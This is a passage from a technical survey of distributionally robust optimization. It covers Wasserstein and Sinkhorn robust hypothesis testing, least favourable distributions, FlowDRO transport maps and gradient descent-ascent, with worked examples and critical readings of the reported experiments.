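Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most $1/4$. The value computed from a sample of 10,000 examples therefore has a standard deviation of at most about 0.005, whatever the dimension of the inputs.

However, the theorem describes variation around the average sample value, which may lie below the population value $V(P)$ for the same reason as in the matching problem, so a small standard deviation does not rule out a large bias. The second theorem is centred on a population value, but for a different problem that adds smooth random noise to the inputs of both the sample and the population. It also requires a condition on the tails of the distribution.

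The assumption that $g$ is unique is restrictive. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes if both have densities with connected supports and the optimal attack leaves some examples unpaired. If the attack pairs all examples, adding a constant to $g$ for one class and subtracting it for the other doesn't change the value of the problem, so the variance in the theorem would depend on an arbitrary choice.

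The guarantee is much weaker for the classifier than for the value. Kim and Kwon bound the expected excess loss of a robust classifier computed from $n$ examples by a constant times $n^{-1/d}$, for inputs of dimension $d\ge3$ with a finite third moment. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving this bound takes $2^{784}$ times as many examples. If the data lie on a bounded set of lower dimension, a number slightly above that dimension replaces $d$. The bound allows any measurable classifier, and a smaller family may need far fewer examples.

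## Robust hypothesis testing from finite samples

Statisticians call the two-class problem robust hypothesis testing. The task is to decide which of two distributions produced an observation, with only approximate knowledge of each. The Wasserstein version replaces the hard limit on how far each point can move with a Wasserstein ball of order 1 around the empirical distribution of each class's samples.

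Let $\hat P_+$ and $\hat P_-$ be the empirical distributions of the $n_+$ training inputs labelled $+1$ and the $n_-$ labelled $-1$. The adversary chooses $Q_+$ within distance $\delta_+$ of $\hat P_+$ and $Q_-$ within $\delta_-$ of $\hat P_-$, and the classes again have equal weight. The classifier can use any measurable score $s(x)$, with no parameter vector, and predicts $+1$ where $s(x)\ge0$. The classifier and the adversary therefore both now choose from infinite-dimensional sets. Because each class has its own ball, the adversary cannot shift one class further by shifting the other less, as it could with a single ball around the labelled data.

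In 1965 Peter Huber solved a version of robust hypothesis testing in which the adversary can replace a fixed share of each class's mass with anything. In his least favourable pair, the ratio of the two densities follows the original ratio in the middle range and is constant above an upper threshold and below a lower one, so no single observation counts as overwhelming evidence for either class. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, note that this solution degenerates when samples replace known densities. Each least favourable distribution then spreads the replaced share evenly over the other class's samples, regardless of distance, and has no mass outside the two sets of samples.

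### A convex bound on the errors

The error rate is not a convex function of the score. Gao, Xie and colleagues, in *Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2018), therefore replace it with a convex loss $L(m)$ of the margin that is never negative, never increases with $m$, equals 1 at $m=0$ and tends to 0 for large margins. Such a loss is at least 1 wherever the classifier errs, so

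$$\text{error rate}\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_+}L(s(x))+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_-}L(-s(x)).$$

For a fixed pair $(Q_+,Q_-)$, we can minimize the right-hand side point by point. If a share $p$ of the mass at $x$ comes from the positive class, the best score $s$ there minimizes $pL(s)+(1-p)L(-s)$. Let $\psi(p)$ be the minimum of this expression.

| Loss $L(m)$ | Best score | Minimum $\psi(p)$ | $\psi(0.05)$ |
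|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,1-m)$ | sign of $2p-1$ | $2\min(p,1-p)$ | 0.10 |
| $\max(0,1-m)^2$ | $2p-1$ | $4p(1-p)$ | 0.19 |
| $\log(1+e^{-m})/\log2$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | entropy of $p$ in bits | 0.29 |
| $e^{-m}$ | $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.44 |

The last column shows how much can be lost through the replacement. Suppose some test keeps both error rates at or below $r<\tfrac12$ for every pair in the balls. If its score is $t$ where it predicts $+1$ and $-t$ elsewhere, the average loss on each class is at most $(1-r)L(t)+rL(-t)$, and minimizing this bound over $t$ gives $\psi(r)$. So if a test with 5% errors exists, the value of the convex problem is at most 0.10 with the hinge loss, but the exponential loss gives only the weaker bound of 0.44. Gao and colleagues state the bound $\psi(r)$ for the sum of the two class losses, but it holds only for their average.

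### From two balls to a finite program

If the adversary moves first, the classifier can use the best score at every point, and the adversary's problem becomes

$$\max_{Q_+,\,Q_-}\ \tfrac12\int\psi(p(x))\,d(Q_++Q_-)(x).$$

With the hinge loss, the integral, including its factor $\tfrac12$, equals the mass that the two distributions share, which is 1 minus their total variation distance. The least favourable pair is therefore the pair with the largest overlap. For the other losses, the least favourable pair minimizes a different divergence between the two distributions.

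Gao and colleagues prove that the min-max problem has the same value as the max-min problem. The usual minimax theorem doesn't apply, because it needs a compact set on one side and a suitable topology on the set of all scores. They solve the max-min problem first, build a nearly optimal score from its solution, and check that no pair of distributions in the balls gives this score a much higher loss than that solution does. Strong duality for a single ball would not be enough. Applying it to the inner maximum still leaves a minimization over all scores, and it doesn't apply to the max-min problem, because the objective there depends on both distributions at each point.

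The max-min problem becomes finite because the adversary can restrict itself to the pooled samples. Suppose each class has one sample, at 0 and at 1 respectively, and both radii are 0.1. The adversary gains only where both distributions have mass. It can move a fifth of each sample's mass to the midpoint, which shifts each distribution by a Wasserstein distance of $0.2\cdot0.5=0.1$, or move a tenth of each sample's mass to the other sample, which shifts each by the same distance. Both plans give a shared mass of 0.2, and hence the same hinge loss. With the exponential loss, the classifier's best value is 0.2 after the first plan and 0.6 after the second, so swapping mass is better for the adversary.

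By the triangle inequality, the adversary never gains by moving mass from both classes to a third point instead of swapping it between the samples. This argument requires the Wasserstein distance to be of order 1. For example, if two samples are distance 1 apart and each class has a budget of 0.01 for the average squared distance, moving mass to the midpoint gives a shared mass of 0.04, while swapping gives only 0.02.

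Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the pooled samples, with $n=n_++n_-$, and let $\pi^+_{lm}$ be the mass that the adversary moves from positive sample $l$ to pooled sample $m$, with $\pi^-_{lm}$ defined likewise. The program of Gao and colleagues is then

$$\max_{\pi^+,\,\pi^-\ge0}\ \frac12\sum_{m=1}^{n}(q^+_m+q^-_m)\,\psi\!\Big(\frac{q^+_m}{q^+_m+q^-_m}\Big),\qquad q^{\pm}_m=\sum_l\pi^{\pm}_{lm},$$

subject to

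$$\sum_m\pi^{\pm}_{lm}=\frac1{n_\pm}\ \text{ for each } l,\qquad \sum_{l,m}\pi^{\pm}_{lm}\,\|x_l-x_m\|\le\delta_\pm.$$

The objective is concave and the constraints are linear. With the hinge loss, the problem is equivalent to a linear program. The input dimension matters only for computing the pairwise distances.

Each of the $n$ samples can send mass to all $n$ locations, so the problem has $n^2$ variables, which is 1 million for 1,000 pooled points and 100 million for 10,000. Storing 100 million numbers in double precision takes 0.8 gigabytes. Gao and colleagues call the complexity nearly independent of the sample size, referring to a bound for first-order methods that grows with the logarithm of $n$ if the objective is Lipschitz. Each iteration still has to handle $n^2$ variables.

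They tested the method on acceleration data from phones that people carried while walking, jogging or climbing stairs. The task was to detect a change of activity quickly. Over 100 sequences, the robust detectors had a shorter average delay at a given false alarm rate than a standard control chart that tracks the mean and covariance. The detector based on the hinge loss did better than the one based on the exponential loss, as expected from the table above.

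### Inputs that are not in the sample

The second limitation is that the least favourable pair has no mass outside the samples. At a new input $x$, the share $p(x)$ is zero divided by zero, so the formulas for the best score are undefined there.

Xie and colleagues extend the classifier to the whole space. They let it randomize, predicting $+1$ with probability $h(x)$, and minimize the sum of the two error rates rather than a surrogate. In one example, the positive class has a single sample at $-2$, the negative class has samples at 1 and 3, and both radii are 1. The least favourable distributions share 0.6 of their mass, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.6. Both distributions put mass 0.28 on the middle sample, so any prediction there is optimal for this pair. But the classifier must also keep the sum at or below 0.6 for every other pair in the balls, which requires $h(1)=0.4$,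 with $h(-2)=1$ and $h(3)=0$. If the middle sample is at 2 instead, farther from the positive sample, its $h$ falls to 0.2.

Away from the samples, the classifier is optimal if $h(x)$ stays between a lower bound, which stops the adversary from gaining by moving positive mass to $x$, and an upper bound, which does the same for negative mass. Both bounds change with distance at a rate equal to the multiplier of the transport budget, which is $1/5$ here. Between $-2$ and 3, they coincide and give $h(x)=(3-x)/5$. At $x=4$, any value from 0 to 0.2 is optimal. From $x=8$ on, any value is optimal because the transport penalty for moving mass that far offsets any gain, so robustness over the balls does not determine how to classify inputs far from the data.

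Xie and colleagues use kernel smoothing to choose a value within the bounds. They replace each atom of the least favourable pair with a small bump, compare the two resulting densities at $x$, and truncate the result to satisfy the bounds. The width of the bumps is a separate parameter from the radii.

### Computing an equilibrium for a parametric classifier

For a classifier with parameters, the adversary may gain by leaving the samples, because the classifier can no longer react separately at each point. Shafiee and colleagues compute a least favourable distribution for this case. Beyond the convexity in $\theta$ that their minimax theorem needs, they assume that

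- the reference distribution consists of finitely many atoms;
- the set of possible inputs is convex, and the transport cost is convex in the destination;
- the loss is the largest of finitely many pieces, each convex in $\theta$ and concave in the input.

The hinge loss of a linear classifier has this form, with the pieces 0 and $1-y\langle\theta,x\rangle$. Their results extend to problems where the adversary cannot change the labels. The logistic loss would need infinitely many pieces.

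The adversary divides the mass of sample $j$ among the pieces, sending mass $q_{ij}$ to piece $i$. Each piece is concave in the input, so one destination per piece is enough. The variables are the mass $q_{ij}$ and the product $\xi_{ij}$ of mass and displacement, because the problem is convex in these but not in mass and displacement. Shafiee and colleagues then exchange the minimum over $\theta$ with the maximum over these variables and replace the inner minimum with its dual, a maximum, which leaves a single convex maximization. Its solution gives a least favourable distribution with mass $q_{ij}$ at $x_j+\xi_{ij}/q_{ij}$.

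The earlier guessing game, with all the mass of $P$ at 0 and a ball of order 2 and radius 1, shows how this works if the loss is $|\theta-v|$. The pieces are $\theta-v$ and $v-\theta$, so the expected loss is

$$(q_1-q_2)\,\theta-\xi_1+\xi_2.$$

If $q_1\ne q_2$, the guesser can make this expression arbitrarily low by choosing $\theta$, so the adversary must set both masses to $\tfrac12$. The budget then requires $2(\xi_1^2+\xi_2^2)\le1$, and the best choice is $\xi_1=-\tfrac12$, $\xi_2=\tfrac12$. Dividing by the masses puts the atoms at $-1$ and $+1$, the same least favourable distribution as with the squared loss.

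If the solution has $q_{ij}=0$ but $\xi_{ij}\ne0$, the program gives only a sequence of distributions whose objective values approach the optimum, because a vanishing share of the mass moves to infinity. The same can happen in the linear problems of order 1, and bounded inputs or a squared transport cost rule it out in both cases. A second convex program, for the min-max problem, gives $\theta^*$. When both solutions exist, they form a Nash equilibrium.

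The program has about $nI(1+d+k)$ variables for $n$ samples, $I$ pieces, $d$ input coordinates and $k$ parameters. For a linear classifier of MNIST images with the hinge loss, this is about 3 million variables for 1,000 samples and 31 million for 10,000. The number of variables grows only linearly with the sample size, but unlike in the program on pooled samples, it depends on the input dimension. The program also does not cover neural networks, because their loss is generally not convex in the parameters.

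In an image classification task, Shafiee and colleagues compared the least favourable distribution with a worst-case distribution for the robust classifier. They report that images from the least favourable distribution could fool even a person, whereas those from the worst-case distribution could fool only an algorithm. Because the labels stay fixed, errors on images that fool a person are not clear evidence of a bad classifier.

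### Smoothing the transport cost

All the distributions computed so far consist of atoms. Wang, Gao and Xie obtain densities instead, in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), by adding an entropy term to the transport cost. With the cost $\tfrac12\|x-z\|^2$ and a weight $\varepsilon>0$, the Sinkhorn discrepancy is

$$S_\varepsilon(\hat P,Q)=\inf_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi\tfrac12\|x-z\|^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\hat P\otimes\nu\big)\Big\},$$

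where $\pi$ ranges over couplings of $\hat P$ and $Q$, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\nu$ is ordinary volume. The KL term is infinite if the coupling sends mass from a sample to a single point, so every sample has to spread its mass.

An equivalent description of the ball makes the effect easier to see. Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Generative Neural Networks for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Hypothesis Testing*, combine the transport cost and the entropy into one divergence. If $\pi_x$ is the distribution of the destinations of mass from $x$, then $Q$ lies in the ball exactly when some coupling satisfies

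$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_x\,\|\,N(x,\varepsilon I)\big)\le\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\rho$ is the original radius plus a constant. When $\rho=0$, every $\pi_x$ must equal $N(x,\varepsilon I)$, a normal distribution around the sample with variance $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. The effective centre of the ball is therefore a smoothed copy of the data.

To derive the dual, put a price $\lambda$ on the budget. For each sample, the adversary now maximizes the expected loss minus $\lambda\varepsilon$ times the divergence. The solution has the density

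$$\pi_x(z)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(z)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|z-x\|^2}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big),$$

and inserting it gives

$$\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\varepsilon\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\,\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(x,\varepsilon I)}\,e^{\ell(z)/(\lambda\varepsilon)}\Big\}.$$

The numerator of the exponent is the expression the adversary maximizes in the Wasserstein dual. Here the adversary spreads each sample's mass over many destinations, with higher density at better ones, instead of sending it all to the best one. The worst-case distribution is the average of these densities over the samples, so it has a density even though the empirical distribution is discrete. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, each density concentrates near the best destinations and the log-average of exponentials approaches the maximum.

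For a loss with constant slope $a>0$ on a line and a budget of $\rho=\tfrac12\delta^2$, the worst case shifts each normal distribution by $\delta$ in the direction of increasing loss without changing its width. The expected loss rises by $a\delta$, as in a Wasserstein ball of order 2. For a curved or kinked loss, smoothing changes the value. With the loss $|v|$, a single data point at 0 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the expected loss is 0.08 when $\rho=0$, while the loss on the data is 0. In high dimensions, smoothing alone can move the data far. For MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.01$, it moves an image by a typical distance of $\sqrt{784\cdot0.01}=2.8$, nearly a third of the norm of an average image.

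A second bias comes from computing the dual with random draws. On average, the logarithm of a sample mean is lower than the logarithm of the true mean. With a single draw $z$ per data point, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave $\ell(z)$, so the method would train on noisy inputs. More draws reduce the bias but increase the computation. Wang, Gao and Xie use stochastic mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent, in a form that allows for biased gradients. They conclude that their method hedges against more reasonable scenarios than Wasserstein DRO and is less conservative, but the linear example shows that this advantage depends on the loss.

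In *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang (2025) notes two drawbacks of working with the dual. The convergence theory often needs a bounded loss, and obtaining the worst-case distribution takes an extra step. Wang therefore works with the original problem and uses sampling algorithms that find the classifier and the worst-case distribution together.

### A generative version

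Zhang and colleagues apply the Sinkhorn discrepancy to the two-class test with the exponential loss. For a fixed pair with densities $q_+$ and $q_-$, the best score is

$$s(x)=\tfrac12\log\frac{q_+(x)}{q_-(x)}.$$

This score is defined wherever the densities are positive, so it applies to new inputs without a separate extension. Earlier Sinkhorn tests approximated the problem with large conic programs, and the computation required also grows rapidly with the sample size. Zhang and colleagues instead train a neural transport map for each class and penalize the Sinkhorn discrepancy rather than fixing a radius.

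Because the smoothed data have a density, Brenier's theorem applies. Each least favourable distribution is the pushforward of the smoothed samples by $\nabla\phi$, the gradient of a convex function. Zhang and colleagues represent $\phi$ by a network that is convex in its input, because its hidden layers combine non-negative weights with convex, increasing activations. A small added multiple of $\|z\|^2$ makes the gradient map invertible. The density at the point $x=\nabla\phi(z)$ then follows from the change-of-variables formula, where $p$ is the density of the smoothed samples:

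$$\log q(x)=\log p(z)-\log\det\nabla^2\phi(z).$$

In each training step, the algorithm draws points from the smoothed data, moves them with the current maps, estimates the loss of the best score and the Sinkhorn penalty, and updates the weights to increase the loss minus the penalty. To compare the two densities at a point, it inverts both maps by solving a convex problem for each. It calculates the determinants exactly in up to 32 dimensions and estimates them by random sampling in higher dimensions.

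Zhang and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate any Lipschitz convex function on a bounded set, though the network size in their bound grows exponentially with the dimension. They do not prove that training finds the best maps. They also prove that the min-max and max-min values are equal, assuming that the exponential of any multiple of the loss has a finite mean under the smoothed data. This assumption fails for the exponential loss when the score grows linearly, as the best score for two shifted normal distributions does.

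They compared their method with standard classifiers and the kernel-smoothed discrete Wasserstein test. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions when a PGD attack can change each feature by up to the stated limit.

| Data | Training samples per class | Limit | Generative Sinkhorn | Discrete Wasserstein | Kernel support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mixtures, 50 dimensions | 10 | 0.2 | 84.8 | 44.3 | 36.2 |
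| MNIST, five digits against five | 25 | 0.2 | 85.5 | 75.6 | 64.7 |
| Higgs particle data, 21 features | 2,000 | 0.1 | 72.3 | no solution | 49.6 |

On the Higgs data, the discrete Wasserstein program gave no acceptable solution within 1,800 seconds. With 10,000 samples per class and no attack, the generative method trained in 3.0 seconds on a laptop with a GPU and reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the support vector machine. On very small samples, the discrete program was faster, taking about 0.3 seconds, while the generative method took up to 2 seconds.

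The results depend strongly on tuning. For normal mixtures in 100 dimensions, Zhang and colleagues tried 56 combinations of $\varepsilon$ and the penalty weight. The best accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 80.8% for the discrete test at its best setting. Accuracy was below 75% in eight combinations, all with $\varepsilon\le0.0005$, and close to guessing in some of them. It was always above 80% when $\varepsilon$ was 0.001 or more. The discrete test was just as sensitive to the width of its kernel, and did no better than guessing when the kernel was too narrow.

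The accuracies under attack are averages over decisions that combine one to ten observations from the same class by majority vote. Voting raises the accuracy of a classifier that is right more than half the time and lowers that of one that is right less often, so the gaps in the table are probably wider than they would be for single inputs.

The attack may also have missed errors. On the Higgs data, the generative method's accuracy was 72.3% when each feature could change by up to 0.1, but 71.9% when the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 0.1. The first limit allows every change that the second does, so a perfect attack on the same classifiers and test data could not leave accuracy higher under the first. With only five trials, differences between runs could explain the gap, but PGD may also work poorly on a score whose gradient passes through two numerically inverted maps.

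## FlowDRO, which learns the worst-case distribution as a flow

Particle methods such as WRM produce only a list of moved training examples, so the search has to start again for each new input. Xu and colleagues propose FlowDRO, which instead trains a neural network as a single transport map $T$ that moves every input. The worst-case distribution is then $T_\#P$. The computation for one pass over the training data grows linearly with the number of examples $n$, whereas the discrete program for hypothesis testing has $n^2$ variables.

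### From distributions to maps

For a fixed classifier, the penalised objective can be written for distributions or for maps:

$$F(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\frac1{2\gamma}W_2(P,Q)^2,\qquad J(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta,T(x))-\frac1{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

Here $T$ ranges over all maps for which the average of $\|T(x)\|^2$ is finite. Xu and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same optimal value if $P$ has a density.

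Take any map $T$. Pairing each $x$ with $T(x)$ gives a coupling of $P$ and $T_\#P$. Since $W_2^2$ is the least average squared distance over all couplings,

$$W_2(P,T_\#P)^2\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\|T(x)-x\|^2,$$

and therefore $J(T)\le F(T_\#P)$. So no map does better than the best distribution. Conversely, take any $Q$. By Brenier's theorem, some map $T_Q$ carries $P$ to $Q$ at an average squared distance of exactly $W_2(P,Q)^2$. Then $J(T_Q)=F(Q)$, so no distribution does better than the best map.

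The same two steps show that if $T$ maximizes $J$, then $T_\#P$ is a worst-case distribution, and that the optimal map from $P$ to any worst-case distribution maximizes $J$.

For a smooth loss, setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives

$$T(x)=x+\gamma\,\nabla_v\ell(\theta,T(x)).$$

Each point moves by $\gamma$ times the gradient of the loss at its destination, rather than at its starting point as in an ordinary gradient step.

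### What the density is for

When the classifier is fixed, the two values are equal even without a density. $J(T)$ is an average of terms that each depend on $T$ at a single point, so the adversary can choose the best destination for each $x$ separately. These choices only have to form a measurable function, since otherwise the average is undefined. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recall a theorem of Rockafellar and Wets that guarantees this under conditions that hold for every Borel distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$, including empirical ones. The highest value of $J(T)$ is then the average of WRM's pointwise maximum $\varphi_\gamma(\theta,x)$, which by strong duality is also the optimal value over distributions.

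Whether $P$ has a density does matter when the radius is fixed. Suppose the loss on a line is 1 for $v\ge1$ and 0 elsewhere, and all the mass of $P$ is at 0. In the $W_2$ ball of radius 0.5, the adversary can move a quarter of the mass to 1, which gives an expected loss of 0.25. A map has to move the whole atom together, and the radius limits that move to 0.5, so the loss stays at 0. Changing $\gamma$ does not help, because the penalised adversary leaves the atom in place for $\gamma<0.5$ and moves all of it to 1 for $\gamma>0.5$. If $P$ is spread evenly from $-0.01$ to $0.01$, the points closest to 1 move first. The share that moves then rises continuously from 0 to 1 as $\gamma$ rises from 0.490 to 0.510, and it is about a quarter at $\gamma=0.495$.

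The density also matters when the objective is not linear in $Q$, as in the max-min problem, where the classifier adapts to $Q$. Choosing destinations point by point then no longer works, but the proof by Brenier's theorem still does, because it requires only that the objective depend on $T$ through $T_\#P$ alone. The guessing game with a single atom was a problem of this kind, and maps were not enough for it.

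However, the density again drops out of the computation, because Xu and colleagues replace the average over $P$ with an average over training examples. A sufficiently flexible map could send each example to its own best destination and do anything between the examples, so its behavior there depends on the network.

### A flow built in blocks

The network does not output the destination directly. It gives a velocity $f(x,t;w)$ at each place and time, where $w$ stands for its weights, and a point follows this velocity for one unit of time:

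$$\dot x(t)=f(x(t),t;w),\qquad x(0)=x,\qquad T(x)=x(1).$$

If the velocity is smooth, two paths never meet, so following the velocity backwards from $T(x)$ recovers $x$. The map is therefore invertible, and $T_\#P$ has a density if $P$ has one. Researchers use the same construction, called a continuous normalizing flow, to turn data into normally distributed noise and back. FlowDRO trains the flow to raise the classifier's loss instead of matching the noise distribution.

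Xu and colleagues build the flow from several blocks, each a smaller flow with its own weights:

1. Train the first block to maximize the average loss at the moved points minus the squared displacement divided by $2\gamma_1$.
2. Fix this block and move all the training examples through it.
3. Train the next block in the same way on the moved examples, with penalty parameter $\gamma_2$, and continue until there are enough blocks.

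The complete map applies the blocks in order. Small blocks need less memory than a single large network, and training can stop once the perturbation is strong enough for the application.

The penalty restarts at each block, so the full flow does not solve the original penalised problem. For the loss $\tfrac12v^2$ on a line, a perfectly trained block with $\gamma=0.5$ doubles a point's distance from zero, so three such blocks move the point 1 to 8. A single penalised problem with $\gamma=1.5$ would have no solution, because the loss would grow faster than the penalty.

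The resulting distribution also may not be the worst case among distributions at the same distance from $P$. Suppose the inputs have two independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12v_1^2+\tfrac14v_2^2$. Three perfect blocks with $\gamma=0.5$ multiply the coordinates by 8 and 2.37, which gives an expected loss of 33.4. The worst-case distribution at the same distance multiplies them by 8.09 and 1.78, which gives a loss of 33.5. The difference is small here but could be larger for a network whose loss changes irregularly.

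### Inputs outside the training set

To sample from the learned distribution, one passes a held-out image or the output of a generative model through the flow's blocks. Any flaws in a generated image also pass through these blocks. Xu and colleagues suggest training a second flow that turns normally distributed noise into ordinary data, so that the two flows together turn noise into worst-case samples. For labelled samples, the noise comes from a mixture of normal distributions with one component per class. *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) describes the same idea as a way to adapt a pre-trained generative model to produce unseen, high-risk scenarios.

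Learning from training examples makes sense only if similar inputs have similar destinations. This is guaranteed when $\gamma$ is below the threshold $1/L$ from the analysis of WRM, because a result of Cheng and colleagues implies that the destinations of two inputs are then at most $1/(1-\gamma L)$ times as far apart as the inputs. Above the threshold, the best destination can jump between neighbouring inputs.

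One can also attack a new image by searching from it directly, which is not necessarily slower than using a learned flow. With three blocks and three time intervals per block, the flow's numerical solver evaluates the velocity network 36 times per image, while WRM takes 15 gradient steps on the classifier. However, the search needs the correct label and the classifier's gradients for each new image, while a trained map that serves all classes needs neither. Zhu and colleagues combine the two approaches on CIFAR-10 features, using learned maps as starting points for a particle search to reduce the computation it requires.

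### What a finite network adds

Cheng and colleagues list three complications that a neural network brings to the problem: approximation error, a bias from the architecture, and non-convex training.

The first two already appear in one dimension. Let $P$ be uniform on the interval from $-1$ to 1, with loss $|v|$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The best map moves every point by 0.5 away from zero, which splits the interval at zero. A flow is continuous, so it has to stretch a small piece of the interval across the gap. If it does this linearly between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, the penalised value is only 0.0008 below the optimum of 0.75, but the map has a slope of 51 there. A network with few weights or little training will produce a gentler slope and a larger error.

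The third complication is that the objective is not concave in the weights $w$, even when the search for each $x$ has a single maximum, so gradient ascent on the weights may stop at a poor map. Because $J(T)$ never exceeds the optimal value, a trained flow gives a lower bound on the penalised worst case. A low loss under the flow may mean that the classifier is robust or that the flow is bad, so FlowDRO cannot certify that the classifier is robust.

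### Attacks on fixed classifiers

Most of the experiments keep the classifier fixed and measure how much the flow's samples worsen its performance. In the comparison with robust hypothesis testing, the classifier separates handwritten 0s from 8s with 99% accuracy on ordinary test images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, first reduces each image to 16 numbers. Xu and colleagues then train a flow of three blocks with $\gamma=5$ on 200 or 500 examples. The baseline is the discrete least favourable pair of Xie and colleagues, smoothed with a normal kernel. The flow's samples give the classifier a higher loss and lower accuracy than the baseline's samples do, at the same or a smaller $W_2$ distance from the data.

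However, the baseline maximizes the overlap of the two classes within Wasserstein balls of order 1 and does not depend on the classifier, whereas the flow is trained against the classifier used in the test. One would therefore expect the flow to harm that classifier more. The comparison does not show which distribution would be harder for other classifiers.

In a larger experiment, Xu and colleagues use a flow, again with three blocks, to attack a network trained on CIFAR-10, now with $\gamma=10$ and a compressed representation of 192 numbers. They compare the flow with PGD attacks at the same average squared distance between original and perturbed test images.

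| Test images | Accuracy (%) | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 87.02 | 2.03 |
| PGD with a Euclidean limit | 61.44 | 6.22 |
| PGD with a limit on each pixel | 41.57 | 10.51 |
| FlowDRO | 24.22 | 32.32 |

At equal average squared distance, the best possible distributional attack would do at least as much harm as any PGD attack, but the PGD attack with the Euclidean limit seems to have been much weaker than its limit allowed. An attack with a pixel limit usually changes most pixels by nearly the full amount, so it moves all images about the same Euclidean distance. An attacker with a Euclidean limit of that size could make almost the same changes and should bring the accuracy down to about 42% or lower. Some of the flow's advantage may come from moving some images farther than others, but some may come from weak baselines.

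Xu and colleagues define the ball by comparing only the distributions of images. Taken literally, this would let the adversary swap labels between images without increasing the Wasserstein distance. The flow moves each image and keeps its label, so it doesn't swap labels. But it can change what an image shows, and on MNIST it turns some 0s into 8s that are still labeled 0.

Xu and colleagues use this effect deliberately in their privacy experiments. Under differential privacy, random noise added to a published result must make it almost impossible to tell whether any one person's record was in the data. They replace this noise with the flow. In one test, the published result is a single MNIST image, and a fixed classifier predicts the digit. In the other, it is the average of nine images, each from a different class, and a classifier trained on such averages predicts the missing digit. In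 both, the flow causes much higher error rates than Gaussian or Laplace noise with the same average perturbation.

These error rates are for classifiers trained on unperturbed images or averages. Both tests use one flow for all the digits. The flow is invertible, so the only information lost is what compressing the images removes. Anyone who knows the flow can undo it apart from that loss, and someone who does not know it could train a new classifier on perturbed images. The flow therefore produces a distribution that is bad for one classifier, not a least favourable distribution. To make the classes harder to separate, the adversary has to move each class differently, as the translation of the two normal classes did. Xu and colleagues leave a formal privacy guarantee to future work.

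### Training a classifier against the flow

Xu and colleagues train a classifier against the flow in only one set of experiments. The algorithm updates $T$ for a few steps with the classifier fixed, then updates the classifier for one step on inputs moved by $T$, and repeats. On MNIST, they use three steps on $T$ per classifier step and a separate map for each digit, so the maps can push the classes toward each other. Each map is a single network that adds a displacement to the image, without a velocity or time steps. On CIFAR-10, they use two steps on $T$ instead of three and move the compressed images with a flow.

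They compare the result with WRM at the same $\gamma=5$, adjusting WRM's inner search so that both methods train for the same time. They then attack the test images with PGD, using budgets stated as a fraction of the images' norm. For budgets below 0.2, which on MNIST corresponds to a Euclidean change of about 1.8, the classifiers trained against the learned map make slightly fewer errors than WRM's, except in one comparison on two CIFAR-10 classes. For larger budgets, they make far fewer errors than WRM's.

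The setting favours a method designed for large perturbations. On MNIST, $\gamma=5$ is more than three times the value that Sinha and colleagues used, so WRM's guarantee probably fails for many of the images. Using the same $\gamma$ also does not give each method the same radius, so the classifiers trained with learned maps may have been trained on larger perturbations, which would help them against large attacks. A comparison at equal average displacement, with $\gamma$ tuned separately for each method, would show how much of the gain comes from learning a map.

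## Gradient descent-ascent on a classifier and a transport map

Training against FlowDRO's map alternates between a few steps on the map and one step on the classifier. Cheng and colleagues study a simpler scheme that updates both at once, with one gradient step each, and prove how quickly it approaches a stationary point. With the classifier as a second variable, the penalised objective over maps is

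$$J(\theta,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta,T(x))-\frac1{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

The classifier minimizes $J$ over $\theta$, and the adversary maximizes it over $T$.

### One gradient step for each side

The gradient in $\theta$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta\ell$ at the moved points. Since $T$ is a function, the gradient in $T$ is also a function, which gives a direction for each destination. To find it, change $T$ to $T+tS$, where $S$ is another function and $t$ is a small number. To first order, $J$ then changes by

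$$t\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big\langle \nabla_v\ell(\theta,T(x))-\frac{T(x)-x}{\gamma},\ S(x)\Big\rangle.$$

The function on the left of the inner product is the gradient $\partial_TJ$. With step sizes $\alpha$ for the classifier and $\eta$ for the map, gradient descent-ascent is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_k,T_k(x)),$$

$$T_{k+1}(x)=T_k(x)+\eta\Big(\nabla_v\ell(\theta_k,T_k(x))-\frac{T_k(x)-x}{\gamma}\Big).$$

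The gradient at $x$ depends on $T$ only through $T(x)$, so each destination moves separately, by the same rule as in WRM's search. But WRM starts each search at the original input and takes 15 steps before it updates the classifier. Descent-ascent keeps the destinations from one classifier step to the next and moves each once. This saves computation if the classifier changes slowly, because the old destinations are then close to the best ones for the new classifier. Cheng and colleagues call the alternative a double loop, in which an inner loop finds the best destinations for the current classifier and an outer loop updates the classifier.

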